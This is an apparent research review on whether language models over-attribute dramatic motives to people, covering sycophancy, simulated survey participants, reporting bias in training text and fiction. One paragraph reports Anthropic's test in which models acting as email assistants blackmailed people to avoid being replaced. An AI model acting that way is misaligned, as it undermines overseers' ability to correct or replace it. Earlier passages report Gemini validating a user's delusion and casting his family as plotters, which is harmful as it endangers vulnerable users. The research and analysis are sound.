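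Praise, however, did not vary with risk. Some safe replies praised Lee, and several of the most harmful ones treated the simulation as fact without praising him.

With the full history, Gemini also gave Lee's family a sinister role. When Lee asked for help with a letter explaining the simulation to them, Gemini refused and warned that they might try to medicate him or lock him down to keep the simulation's "script" going. It correctly predicted that his relatives would be worried about him, but it treated their worry as part of a plot.

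GPT-5.2 sometimes made the opposite mistake when it had no conversation history, choosing a mundane reading that was too charitable. Lee meant it literally when he claimed to have administrator powers over reality, but GPT-5.2 treated the claim as a metaphor and offered to help him write a creative manifesto.

Nicholls and colleagues collected only one reply for each combination of model, history and message. When they collected five more replies for two of these combinations, the models mostly took the same position. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer versions may behave differently.

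### Telling the same events flatly and dramatically

A test could separate sycophancy from an independent tendency to infer dramatic motives by describing the same event in several ways. Suppose researchers collect real cases in which a manager moves a meeting and one employee doesn't hear about it. They ask each manager soon afterwards what happened, and find that 5% of the omissions were deliberate. They then write four versions of the employee's message, keeping the facts the same, and ask a model how likely it is that the manager acted on purpose.

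The table shows invented answers from three imaginary models. One agrees with the user, one infers a plot in every situation, and one bases its answer on the style of the message.

| Version of the message | Agrees with the user | Sees plots everywhere | Follows the style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with no opinion | 5% | 30% | 5% |
| Plain, "I think she wanted me out of the way" | 40% | 30% | 5% |
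| Plain, "I think she just forgot" | 2% | 30% | 5% |
| Vivid and emotional, with no opinion | 5% | 30% | 40% |

The difference between the model's answers to the two messages that state an opinion measures sycophancy. Its answer to the plain message without an opinion shows whether it adds drama that nobody supplied. Comparing that answer with its answer to the vivid message shows how much the model reacts to style. Real models would probably show a mix of these patterns.

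A user's suspicion is normally evidence. An employee who thinks the manager acted on purpose may know about earlier incidents, so a sensible reader should consider that explanation somewhat more likely. The researchers would therefore need to assign the opinions and styles at random and tell the model that they had done so. A model that still followed the user's opinion would be giving it too much weight.

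Choi and colleagues came close to part of this design by rewriting the same problems with and without the presumption that the user was right, but they measured agreement rather than inferred motives. Wu and Shi measured motives and compared a plain story with one that included a grudge. But the sentence they added supplied a new fact, so it changed the evidence as well as how the story was told.

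An informal check by Nicholls and colleagues comes closest to testing a change of style alone. When Lee declared his love without any earlier conversation, Grok replied that it had no emotions or consciousness. When the researchers added plot details, such as a name for the chatbot and discoveries the two had shared, Grok declared its love in return. Other messages produced similar reversals. The researchers didn't ask Grok what it thought Lee wanted, but in its most harmful replies, its reasoning sometimes included a remark that the user seemed to be role-playing. In those cases Grok inferred a mundane motive, mistaking a person in crisis for someone playing a game, and its reply was dramatic because it joined in.

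## Predicting how people will respond in experiments and surveys

Researchers ask language models to respond to surveys and experiments as a person would. If models overrate dramatic motives, these simulated participants should react more strongly than real ones to a frightening message or an unfair deal. Researchers can test this without knowing what people privately want, because they compare the models' responses with what real participants answered or did.

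### How a simulated experiment works

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated a large experiment on persuading people about climate change. Their procedure is typical:

1. Turn a real participant's details into a short profile. One describes a 39-year-old man in the United States who went to college, places himself at 87 on a scale from 0 (extremely liberal) to 100 on social issues, and thinks that 51% of climate scientists blame humans for climate change.
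2. Tell the model to answer as this person would.
3. If the real participant saw a persuasive message, add it.
4. Ask the survey questions and record the answers.
5. After doing this for every participant, subtract the average answer without the message from the average answer with it. The difference is the simulated effect.

A simulation can get the direction of an effect right but its size wrong, or make people's answers too similar. Suppose a message raises average support for a policy from 50 to 53 on a 100-point scale. Researchers often divide such an effect by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary. The table uses invented numbers to compare real people with three simulations.

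| | Average without message | Average with message | Effect | Standard deviation | Effect ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50 | 53 | 3 | 20 | 0.15 |
| Reactions too strong | 50 | 59 | 9 | 20 | 0.45 |
| People too alike | 50 | 53 | 3 | 8 | 0.38 |
| Support too high throughout | 65 | 68 | 3 | 20 | 0.15 |

Every simulation shows the effect in the right direction. When the simulated people are too alike, the effect measured in standard deviations is two and a half times too large, even though the message moved the average by the right amount. When support is 15 points too high throughout, the effect is exactly right even though the answers are unrealistic.

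### From doubled effects to nearly accurate ones

The best-known early test is *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), which collected 70 American survey experiments with 476 effects and had GPT-4 simulate the participants. The simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, and the model predicted at least as accurately as human forecasters.

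The version published in 2026, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues' *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and reports that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of effects. In a commentary on the paper, the economist Steve Bickley says the simulated effects were about twice as large as the real ones. As with the emotion ratings described earlier, predictions can correlate highly with the real results and still be too large.

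A model that over-attributes dramatic motives should exaggerate the effects of emotional messages more than those of dull ones, so a general tendency to overestimate effects is only weak evidence of this bias. A natural test would use appeals that feature one named victim, which tend to move people more than statistics do.

Other early studies mainly measured whether models predicted the right outcome. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reached 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, but its method did poorly on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. People often have strong feelings about these subjects, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the models expected reactions that were too strong. Cui, Li and Zhou repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and, according to *The AI interviewer*, recovered 76% of the main effects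 but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

Newer models exaggerate much less, at least when researchers ask them to forecast the effect directly instead of simulating each participant. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the registered plans of economics studies and asked them to forecast results that came out after the models' knowledge cut-off dates. The main sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers. For the most recent papers, Vivalt fitted a line predicting the real results from each model's forecasts. The slope was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra and 0.90 for Claude Fable 5, so when a model forecast an effect one unit larger, the real effect was on average about 0.9 units larger. A model that doubled every effect would have a slope of 0.5. The remaining gap may not be exaggeration,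 because random errors in the forecasts also lower the slope.

Vivalt's study used different models, a different method and different kinds of experiment from the GPT-4 study, so we can't tell which change reduced the overestimation. Responses to economic interventions are also unlikely to involve revenge or crisis, so a model could forecast them well and still misjudge how people react to an insult.

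### Realistic answers with inaccurate effects

When researchers can't compare simulated effects with real ones, they often check whether the simulated answers look realistic. Li and Ji tested whether this check works, using an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. Each participant was either in a control group with no intervention or received one of 11 interventions, such as reading about the scientific consensus or writing a letter to a future generation. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and effort on a task that paid for tree planting, all on 100-point scales. Three small models simulated all the participants. The table compares the models with two ordinary statistical methods, linear regression and LASSO (a form of regression that discards weak predictors).

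| Method | Average error in a person's answers | Average error in an effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.3 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 24.5 | 8.7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 26.1 | 9.1 |
| Linear regression | 23.0 | 4.4 |
| LASSO | 23.7 | 4.3 |

The models predicted individual answers about as well as the regressions, but their errors on effects were twice as large. Across countries, the two kinds of error correlated at only 0.10. When the prompt included six similar participants' real answers, all three models predicted individuals better overall, but their estimates of effects got worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For example, Claude's error for tree planting rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

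The table's comparison favors the regressions, because Li and Ji fitted them to real answers from every condition, including those of people who had seen each message. With the ordinary prompt, the models had no such data. The average country also had only about 80 people per condition, so the measured effects are noisy, which lowers the correlation. But noise can't explain why a more realistic prompt raised Claude's error fivefold.

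The errors went in both directions. Li and Ji looked closely at GPT-4o-mini's predictions for three interventions. The model overestimated how much attitudes would change when people read that 99% of climate scientists agree, or that concern about the climate is growing. It underestimated how much tree planting would increase when people imagined their lives in 2030 and wrote a letter back to their present selves. A bias towards drama would be more likely to exaggerate the effect of this vivid, personal exercise than that of the statement about scientists. However, these errors concern different outcomes, and a model that only reads the instructions for an exercise may miss what people get from doing it.

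### Deaths, blame and punishment

A foreign-policy experiment comes closer to testing whether models expect people to infer hostility. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to repeat three experiments that Kertzer and colleagues published in 2022. In one, participants read about a damaging military incident and judged whether the other side had intended it. Both the human participants and GPT-4o's simulated individuals were more inclined to see hostile intent when the incident caused deaths.

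The results differed when participants first discussed the incident in groups of equals. Deaths still increased suspicion in the human groups but had no reliable effect in the simulated ones. In selected transcripts, the simulated members emphasised the phrase "without further information" and agreed to wait for more facts. This caution resembles GPT-4's reluctance to say whether Lisa knew about the curtains and is the opposite of inferring a hostile plot. In groups with a leader, deaths increased suspicion in both the human and simulated groups.

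A fairness game gives clearer signs of overreaction. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 model agents, each with an assigned persona, with 1,017 people. A follow-up brought the human total to 1,159. In the game, one player splits 30 points with another. An observer, who has 10 points and nothing at stake in the split, can pay between 0 and 9 of them to cut the first player's earnings to zero. Observers rate their feelings after seeing the split and again after deciding.

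All four models punished more often than people did. They also reported feeling worse about unfair splits, by 19 to 48 points on a scale from −100 to 100. People punished more often as splits became less fair, and less often as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment rate jumped as soon as the split changed from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high.

Liu and colleagues then trained a program to predict each decision and estimated how much each factor contributed. Cost accounted for 31% of the total for people and 11% to 28% for the models. The share for how good or bad the observer felt was 21% for people, but 43% for o3-mini and 41% for DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models.

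More advanced models were closer to people only in some respects. The reasoning models, o3-mini and R1, were more sensitive to cost than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishment cost more. But feelings were the largest factor for the reasoning models, while fairness was the largest for people and the other two models. o3-mini was the most like people in the overall pattern linking emotions to decisions, with a correlation of 0.75, but R1 (0.62) was no closer than V3 (0.63).

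The procedure explains some of the punishment. Asking observers to report their feelings made people punish more, and it had a larger effect on three of the four models. Points are worth nothing to a model, so it may spend them on punishment without anything resembling outrage.

Like the studies of how models gamble, the game recorded what the agents chose, not what they expected others to choose, so it is only indirect evidence about how models understand people. Each model was playing a persona, so its choices were partly predictions of what that character would do, but the results don't separate the character's judgement from the model's own habits. A direct test would ask the model what share of people would give up five points to punish a 16–14 split, then compare its answer with the actual share.

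### Other reasons for exaggerated reactions

Too little variation between simulated people can distort even the raw size of an effect. Suppose a message raises the share of people who choose a policy from 45% to 55%. If a model gives every simulated person the most common answer, nobody chooses the policy without the message and everybody does with it. The simulated effect is then 100 percentage points instead of 10. But if the real shares are 60% and 70%, the simulated effect is zero. Some predictions of choices between gambles were all-or-nothing in this way, and so were the models' punishments in the fairness game. Too little variation would exaggerate some effects and hide others, so this explanation fits the climate results better than it fits GPT-4's general overestimation.

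Simulated people's answers can also vary more than real people's. In Zhu and colleagues' simulated groups, answers varied less than people's on two tasks, including the one about hostile intent. On the third, a choice between a safe and a risky response to an epidemic, the variance was higher in simulated groups with a leader (0.178) than in human ones (0.142). Detailed profiles brought the spread of individual answers closer to people's on two tasks. The treatments still had detectable effects on both, so low variation can't be the only source of those effects.

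Stereotyping is another possible cause. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) call a simulation a caricature if it exaggerates what is distinctive about a group instead of responding meaningfully to the topic. GPT-4 focused on issues of identity when it wrote about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, but kept to the topic when it wrote as "a person".

Their test has two steps. First, a classifier tries to tell the group's simulated answers from those of an unspecified person. If it can't, there is no caricature. The second step measures exaggeration by comparing three kinds of text from the model:

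exaggeration = (S − T) ÷ (G − T)

S, T and G each measure how much more a text resembles typical talk about the group than typical talk about the topic. S is the value for the simulated answers, T for answers on the topic from an unspecified person, and G for text written as a member of the group with no topic given. If T is −0.2, G is 0.3 and S is 0.1, the score is 0.6, so the answers are 60% of the way from talk about computers to talk about identity.

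GPT-4's simulations of political and marginalised groups were highly susceptible to caricature, and so were its simulations on general, uncontroversial topics. Bringing identity into a discussion of electronics resembles adding drama to a mundane subject. But the score uses only the model's own text, so it doesn't show how often real nonbinary people would mention identity. A caricature also doesn't have to be dramatic. If every simulated accountant talked about spreadsheets, that would be a caricature too.

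Simulated people can also be too consistent. In the climate experiment, the correlation between real people's beliefs and their tree planting was only 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulation it was 0.39, or 0.75 when the model had to work out each person's values first. The simulated people were simpler than real people because they acted more consistently on their beliefs, but those beliefs weren't necessarily dramatic.

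Research on life satisfaction also suggests that models can exaggerate factors that people often discuss. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) found that models overstated the effect of education and seemed to overgeneralise the psychological harm of unemployment. Losing a job could be dramatic, but education hardly is, so prominence in public discussion explains both errors better than drama does.

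A third possible explanation is that models learn from published results to predict large effects, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that worked. GPT-4's predictions still correlated highly with real effects for studies that were not public by its training cut-off, so it wasn't just reproducing results from its training data. It could still have learned to predict that treatments generally work. But the newer models were presumably trained on much of the same literature, and Vivalt found that they exaggerate effects only slightly, so training on published successes doesn't make large overestimates inevitable.

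### What users of simulated participants should check

Users should first compare simulated effects with real effects from similar experiments, preferably ones published after the model's cut-off date. They should do this separately for attitudes and behaviour, and in the original units as well as in standard deviations. To look for a bias towards drama, they could compare emotional and plain messages whose real effects are equally large. If the model exaggerates the effects of both equally, a bias towards drama isn't causing the exaggeration.

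If no comparable experiment exists, users can remove or reverse a message's argument and see whether the simulated effect changes accordingly. When Li and Ji did this, simulated attitudes generally changed with the argument, but simulated tree planting showed no consistent pattern. Passing this test doesn't prove that the simulated effect is the right size.

Users should repeat these checks whenever they change models. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a study based on about 208,000 participants. The study found that training models to be useful assistants also makes them worse at simulating people, and that this effect grows with each generation. The best model for forecasting results may therefore not be the best for simulating participants.

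A small human sample can correct some errors:

corrected effect = simulated effect for everyone + (real effect in the sample − simulated effect in the sample)

Suppose the simulated effect is 8 points for everyone and 7 points for the sampled people, but the real effect in the sample is 3 points. The simulation overstated the sample's effect by 4 points, so the corrected effect for everyone is 8 − 4 = 4 points. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) provide software that helps researchers choose among such correction methods and divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

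Users should also check whether the simulation adds anything to the human sample. Zhu and colleagues used a quarter of the human data to correct the simulation, which cut the typical error in individual effects from 0.224 to 0.112. But in a comparison of average errors, the full correction (0.100) did worse than the same human data alone (0.086). A version that gave the simulation only a small weight (0.085) did barely better than the human data alone.

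## Whether training text explains the pattern: reporting bias, fiction and later training

Just as someone who knew experiments only from journals would expect most of them to work, a model that knows people only from text might expect too much drama. This explanation for a bias towards dramatic motives has four premises:

1. People write about unusual events more often than ordinary ones, relative to how often each happens.
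2. Language models learn how often things occur in text.
3. They use those frequencies as priors about real people.
4. Later training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, doesn't correct the result.

Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) defend a broad version of this explanation in *The Storyteller in the Model*. They argue that models absorb heroes, villains and the build-up and release of tension from human writing, and drift towards these patterns as a conversation gets longer. They reviewed existing research, much of it only loosely related, and ran no experiments. One study they cite found that long prompts full of examples of forbidden behaviour weakened the effect of models' safety training. This is good evidence that patterns in a prompt can change what a model does, but those patterns don't have to be stories.

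### What people write down

The classic evidence of reporting bias comes from *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013), which looked up how often various phrases occurred in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006.

| Phrase | Occurrences |
|---|---|
| spoke | 11,577,917 |
| laughed | 3,904,519 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 |
| breathed | 725,034 |
| hugged | 610,040 |
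| was late | 368,922 |
| was on time | 23,997 |

Reporting bias is towards whatever is worth mentioning, which is only sometimes dramatic. "Murdered" occurs almost four times as often as "breathed", but "spoke" and "laughed" are both more common than "murdered". Lateness isn't dramatic either, yet someone who took the last two rows as a record of real life would conclude that people are late 94% of the time.

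For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme could compare mentions in text with official figures. The last column below shows the number of mentions divided by the number of US crashes in 2006.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The web text also covers other years and countries, so the last column is useful only for comparing vehicles. By that measure, a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash.

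Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for reporting bias. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, they argue that speakers leave out what their listeners already know. They add that speakers prefer to talk about what interests people. Both reasons should apply to motives. For example, people rarely report that a colleague sent an email because she needed a file. Gordon and Van Durme's list of basic facts that text seldom states includes that people do things for reasons such as getting food, avoiding loss or asking for information.

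The effect on a prior is easy to calculate:

odds of a dramatic motive in text = odds in life × (how often people write about a dramatic case ÷ how often they write about a mundane one)

In the goodbye-message example, 1% of writers were in crisis, so the odds were 1 to 99. If people write about a crisis 25 times as often as about an ordinary difficult message, the odds in text are 25 to 99, a probability of about 20%, which is the prior of the imaginary reader who learned about people from stories. A factor of 25 is much smaller than the factor for plane crashes, so reporting bias could easily be strong enough to cause the problem.

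But Gordon and Van Durme counted events, not motives, and the factor for motives could be much smaller, because a lot of text isn't a report about anyone. When someone asks a forum how to remove a stain, the post itself is an ordinary act with an ordinary motive. The web contains a vast number of such posts, so a model trained on them is exposed to mundane motives even if nobody describes them.

### What models learn from it

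Early language models inherited the bias. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that the models overstated the frequency of very rare events even more than their training text did. When BERT, a 2018 model, filled the blank in "The person is ___", its most likely words included "killed", "married" and "dying".

A later study, *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023), tested whether five models could distinguish possible events from impossible ones, and likely events from unlikely ones. It compared the probabilities each model assigned to pairs of similar sentences. The models almost always assigned a higher probability to a possible event ("The teacher bought the laptop") than to an impossible one ("The laptop bought the teacher"). They were less consistent, though still better than chance, when both events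 were possible but one was unlikely, as with a nanny tutoring a boy and a boy tutoring a nanny. Guessing motives requires knowing which possible explanations are likely. Resigning and planning suicide are both possible reasons for a goodbye message, and the reader has to know which is more common.

These models were trained only to predict text, with no further training as assistants. The newest, MPT, dates from 2023, so the results are poor evidence about current models. Studies of colour give a better idea of how the bias changes as models grow, because researchers can check a model's answers against what people see.

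Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) report in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. Writers mention the colour when the banana isn't ripe. The researchers asked people how often 521 common objects have each of 11 colours, then compared their answers with those of small language models. The models' answers matched the text more closely than they matched people's judgements.

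Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues repeated the test with much larger models in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). The table shows how often each method chose the right colour for the 198 objects with one typical colour, such as carrots. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The parameter counts for GPT-3 are outside estimates. The prompts for the GPT-3 and PaLM models began with five worked examples.

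| Method | Right colour |
|---|---|
| Counting phrases in books | 44% |
| RoBERTa, 335 million parameters | 43% |
| GPT-3, 350 million | 20% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 32% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 54% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 82% |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 81% |

The largest models were right almost twice as often as a simple count of phrases, so they had learned more from text than which words occur together. Gordon and Van Durme describe how a reader can work out what is normal from hints in text, even though writers rarely state it. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day.

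The result for colour may not carry over to motives. Liu and colleagues began their prompt with "It is known that most", which calls for the typical case, and they suggest that the models may have learned what "most" signals. A person who messages a chatbot doesn't ask what most senders of such messages want, so a model that could answer that question might still not use the answer when inferring what the person wants. Models made a similar mistake in the block task described earlier, where they could list what the director saw but didn't use that information when choosing a block.

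The colour tests are also four years old. The closest evidence on current models is Vivalt's study of economics experiments, in which Claude Fable 5 and other recent models forecast the size of real effects with little exaggeration. This makes it less plausible that current models simply repeat the frequencies in text, but those forecasts were also answers to direct questions and didn't concern motives.

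### Mistaking life for a story

A model might know how common a motive is in real life but be unsure whether it is reading about real life. Gordon and Van Durme note that reporting bias varies by genre, and a good text predictor has to adapt to this, since a threat is more likely in a thriller than in an office email. Its estimate then depends on which genre it thinks it is reading:

P(motive) = P(story) × P(motive in a story) + P(real life) × P(motive in real life)

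Each probability here depends on the wording of the message. Suppose the message is "We need to talk about what you did" and, to use invented numbers, the sender intends a threat 60% of the time in fiction and 2% of the time in real offices. A model that is certain the message comes from a real office should put the chance of a threat at 2%. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the message comes from a story, its estimate should be 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2% = 7.8%, nearly four times as high, even though it knows both rates exactly.

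Stories also teach readers to expect details to matter. The playwright Anton Chekhov advised that a gun on the wall in the first act should go off later, and authors generally cut what serves no purpose. Real inboxes, by contrast, are full of details that lead to nothing. A model that reads an inbox as if someone had written it for effect will connect unrelated facts.

This problem affects Anthropic's best-known safety test of 2025, in which models acting as email assistants often used blackmail to avoid being replaced. Anthropic cautioned that the scenario placed many important facts side by side, which may have encouraged models to use them all. Critics argue that the scenario was so obviously a plot that the models simply continued the story. Defenders reply that contrived tests are still useful, because a dangerous action does the same damage whether or not the model thought the situation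 was fictional, and real situations sometimes look like plots too. Both sides can be right, because the test can show what a model is capable of doing and still be poor evidence of how it interprets ordinary email.

Models that had thoroughly absorbed the structure of stories should at least recognise suspense well. *Do Language Models Agree with Humans Perceptions of Suspense in Stories?* (Matlin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated four psychological studies with ten models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The texts included James Bond excerpts and E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman", which the models rated in 65 consecutive pieces.

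The models were fairly good at judging whether a passage was suspenseful at all. Nine of them agreed with people on every Bond excerpt, but people rated every version of those excerpts above the midpoint of the scale, so a program that called everything suspenseful would also have scored 100%. The models were poor at judging how suspenseful passages were, rating some too high and others too low. In the longer stories, they usually followed the general rise and fall of suspense but were much less reliable at the points where it turned.

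The models' most serious failure was to miss suspense in passages that seem harmless alone but are tense because of what happened earlier. Matlin and colleagues also damaged the texts, for example by swapping words or shuffling sentences. They expected this to lower people's ratings, but they report only the models' ratings, which mostly changed by less than a point. They conclude that the models reacted to cues within each passage and didn't follow the story as a whole. Newer models may do better, but these ones seem to react to tense words rather than see a plot developing everywhere.

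Results from earlier sections also count against the idea that models simply learned from stories to expect drama. In Inoshita and colleagues' study, subtracting the average excess corrected little of the error in the emotion labels. In Wu and Shi's test, Gemma almost never named revenge as a motive until a sentence gave the employee a grudge.

Gemma's jump after that hint fits the idea that details in a story are included because they matter, since a grudge is the kind of detail an author includes on purpose. But a grudge is also real evidence that someone wants revenge, so the jump doesn't prove that Gemma was treating the text as fiction.

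### What later training changes

Any bias from text also has to persist through the training that turns a model into an assistant. Rigby and colleagues acknowledge this objection to their own account. Developers repeatedly retrain models on human judgements of good answers, so the model people talk to differs from the one that learned from raw text.

Researchers can study what this training does by measuring how strongly a single person's story outweighs a statistic. People are widely thought to spend more on saving identified victims than on saving an equal number of unidentified ones. In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) considered four possible causes of this effect, including that a single case is more vivid.

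*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026) tested 16 models for this effect. Each model decided how many of five imaginary dollars to give to charity after reading either about one named child or about food shortages affecting millions. The table shows the average gifts for nine of the models. The last column divides the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation of the model's answers.

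| Model | Named child | Statistics | Difference | Difference ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | $1.60 | 1.55 |
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | $1.18 | 1.56 |
| Llama 3 70B, assistant | $5.00 | $4.01 | $0.99 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | $0.87 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | $0.86 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | $0.40 | 0.40 |
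| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −$0.05 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −$0.30 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −$0.68 | −0.85 |

Across all 16 models, the effect was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with about 0.10 in a 2016 analysis of studies on people. A large replication in 2023 found no effect in people. Models that favour the named child may therefore show another kind of reporting bias, reproducing what charity appeals and psychology papers lead readers to expect rather than how people behave.

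Raiyan concludes that training models as assistants amplifies the effect. The main evidence is that the effect roughly tripled in Llama 3 70B after this training, from 0.47 to 1.38 standard deviations. But the difference in money rose only from 86 to 99 cents. Most of the increase in standard deviations comes from the assistant's answers varying less, which also distorts results when simulated survey participants are too alike. The increase could be larger than 13 cents, because the assistant always gave the named child the full $5 and couldn't give more. Raiyan also warns that the two versions of the model may differ in ways other than this training.

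The differences between assistants are clearer. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.2 both come from OpenAI, but one strongly favoured the named child and the other favoured the millions. Later training apparently doesn't shift all models in the same direction.

Reasoning doesn't have a consistent effect either. In a separate experiment, models gave the named child 17 cents more when they answered at once and 42 cents more when asked to think step by step. Raiyan suggests that each step added an emotional justification to the last, but hasn't yet checked this against the models' written reasoning. Asking the models to think about lives saved per dollar eliminated the difference. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, which can reason without being prompted to, favoured the millions in the first experiment.

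When asked, models described the bias correctly 94.5% of the time, but explaining it to them made it worse. After reading the explanation, they gave the named child as much as before and the statistical victims 18 cents less. Telling a model the base rate might likewise fail to correct its view of people, since it might be able to state the figure without applying it.

These experiments measure generosity, not beliefs about motives, and the model may not have been giving its own answer. The prompts for nine of the ten experiments told it to respond "as a person would". The child was Rokia, a seven-year-old from Mali who appears in a famous 2007 study of the effect, so some models may have repeated that study's result from their training text.

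Research on role play shows how hard it is to separate the effects of training text from those of later training. Rigby and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Yi and colleagues in which models portrayed characters less faithfully the more villainous the characters were, and replaced subtle malice with crude aggression. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training. Rigby and colleagues suggest that kindly characters dominate human writing, and that safety training itself derives from this. If so, text should make models too charitable about people. That fits their view of Dr Bauer but contradicts the idea that text makes them see villains. Training text could be used to explain either result, so an explanation based on it needs to specify in advance which one it predicts.

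### The fiction that models write

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison of human and model fiction, found that models write tamer stories than one might expect if they had been trained on a lot of melodrama. The researchers had a model work out a premise for each of 10,272 published short stories. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote stories from the same premises. Gemini 3 Flash also scored all the stories, including its own, on 304 features, and its scores agreed well with people's on a sample.

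| Feature | Models' stories | People's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The main character's choices settle the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Ends in inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| Morally ambivalent main character | 38% | 59% |
| Shows emotion mainly through the body | 81% | 38% |

The typical story written by a model has one plot, a decent hero and a lesson. Claude's stories escalated the least. Russell and colleagues cite earlier studies with similar findings. Beguš (2024) found fewer unexpected twists and less emotional ambiguity in GPT's stories than in people's, and Nonaka and Perry (2025) found simpler social networks in AI fiction.

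The models' stories have mild plots, but the feelings in them are often heightened. Where a person might write that a character "felt afraid", a model tends to describe a tightening chest and cold sweat. Gemini gave 88% of its stories a bleak and oppressive setting. Some models similarly detect too much emotion in Reddit comments.

This evidence weakens but doesn't refute the claim that models are generally biased toward drama. Russell and colleagues supplied the premises, so the study didn't test whether models would pick dramatic ones. All five models were also assistants. Their base versions might write more dramatic stories, in which case later training would have reduced a bias that the training text created. A model could also write undramatic stories but still infer dramatic motives when it reads about people.

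The tidiness may matter more than the mildness. In a story with one plot and a clear chain of causes, everything happens for a reason and every character's feelings are significant. A model that read real messages this way would attribute too much intention to people, but not much malice. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz found roughly this pattern when models taking notes on real conversations added unsupported but ordinary beliefs and goals.

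### An experiment on training data

Comparing finished models can't settle the question, because they differ in their text, their size and their later training all at once. Researchers would have to change the text and keep everything else the same. An invented town would let them know exactly how often each motive really occurs:

1. Write a record of what the residents do and why, with a dramatic motive behind 5% of their actions.
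2. Produce several sets of news, letters and gossip about the town. In one, dramatic cases get as much coverage as mundane ones. In the others they get 5 or 25 times as much. Every set also includes indirect hints about what is normal, since otherwise no reader could correct for the coverage.
3. Train copies of the same base model on the different sets.
4. Show each copy new messages from residents and ask how likely each motive is.
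5. Give every copy the same training as an assistant and ask again.

If r is how many times as much coverage dramatic cases get, the results should follow a line:

log(odds the model gives to a dramatic motive) = a + b × log(r)

For messages with no clue to the motive, a model that copied its text would have b = 1, and its estimates would rise from 5% to 21% and then 57% as coverage increased. A model that fully corrected for coverage would have b = 0 and answer 5% at every level of coverage. A model that exaggerated the bias, as Shwartz and Choi found early models did, would have b above 1. The change in b between the last two steps would measure how much later training corrects for coverage.

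The same design could test the effect of genre. Researchers could label the dramatic texts as short stories in one version and as news in another. If a model keeps fiction and life apart, the texts should affect its inferences about the residents when they are labeled as news but not when they are labeled as stories.

An experiment with an invented town can show how models learn, but not whether real text has this effect on them. To test that, researchers would have to run a second, more expensive experiment and train two models from scratch, one on ordinary data and one with the fiction replaced by an equal amount of letters, manuals and forum posts. Both models would then infer the motives of real people who had reported what they wanted. Removing fiction might also make a model worse at understanding people overall, so researchers would have to count the dramatic motives each model misses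 as well as those it invents. If the model trained without fiction invented fewer dramatic motives than the other and missed no more, fiction would be part of the cause. If both models were well calibrated until they were trained as assistants, that training would be the cause.
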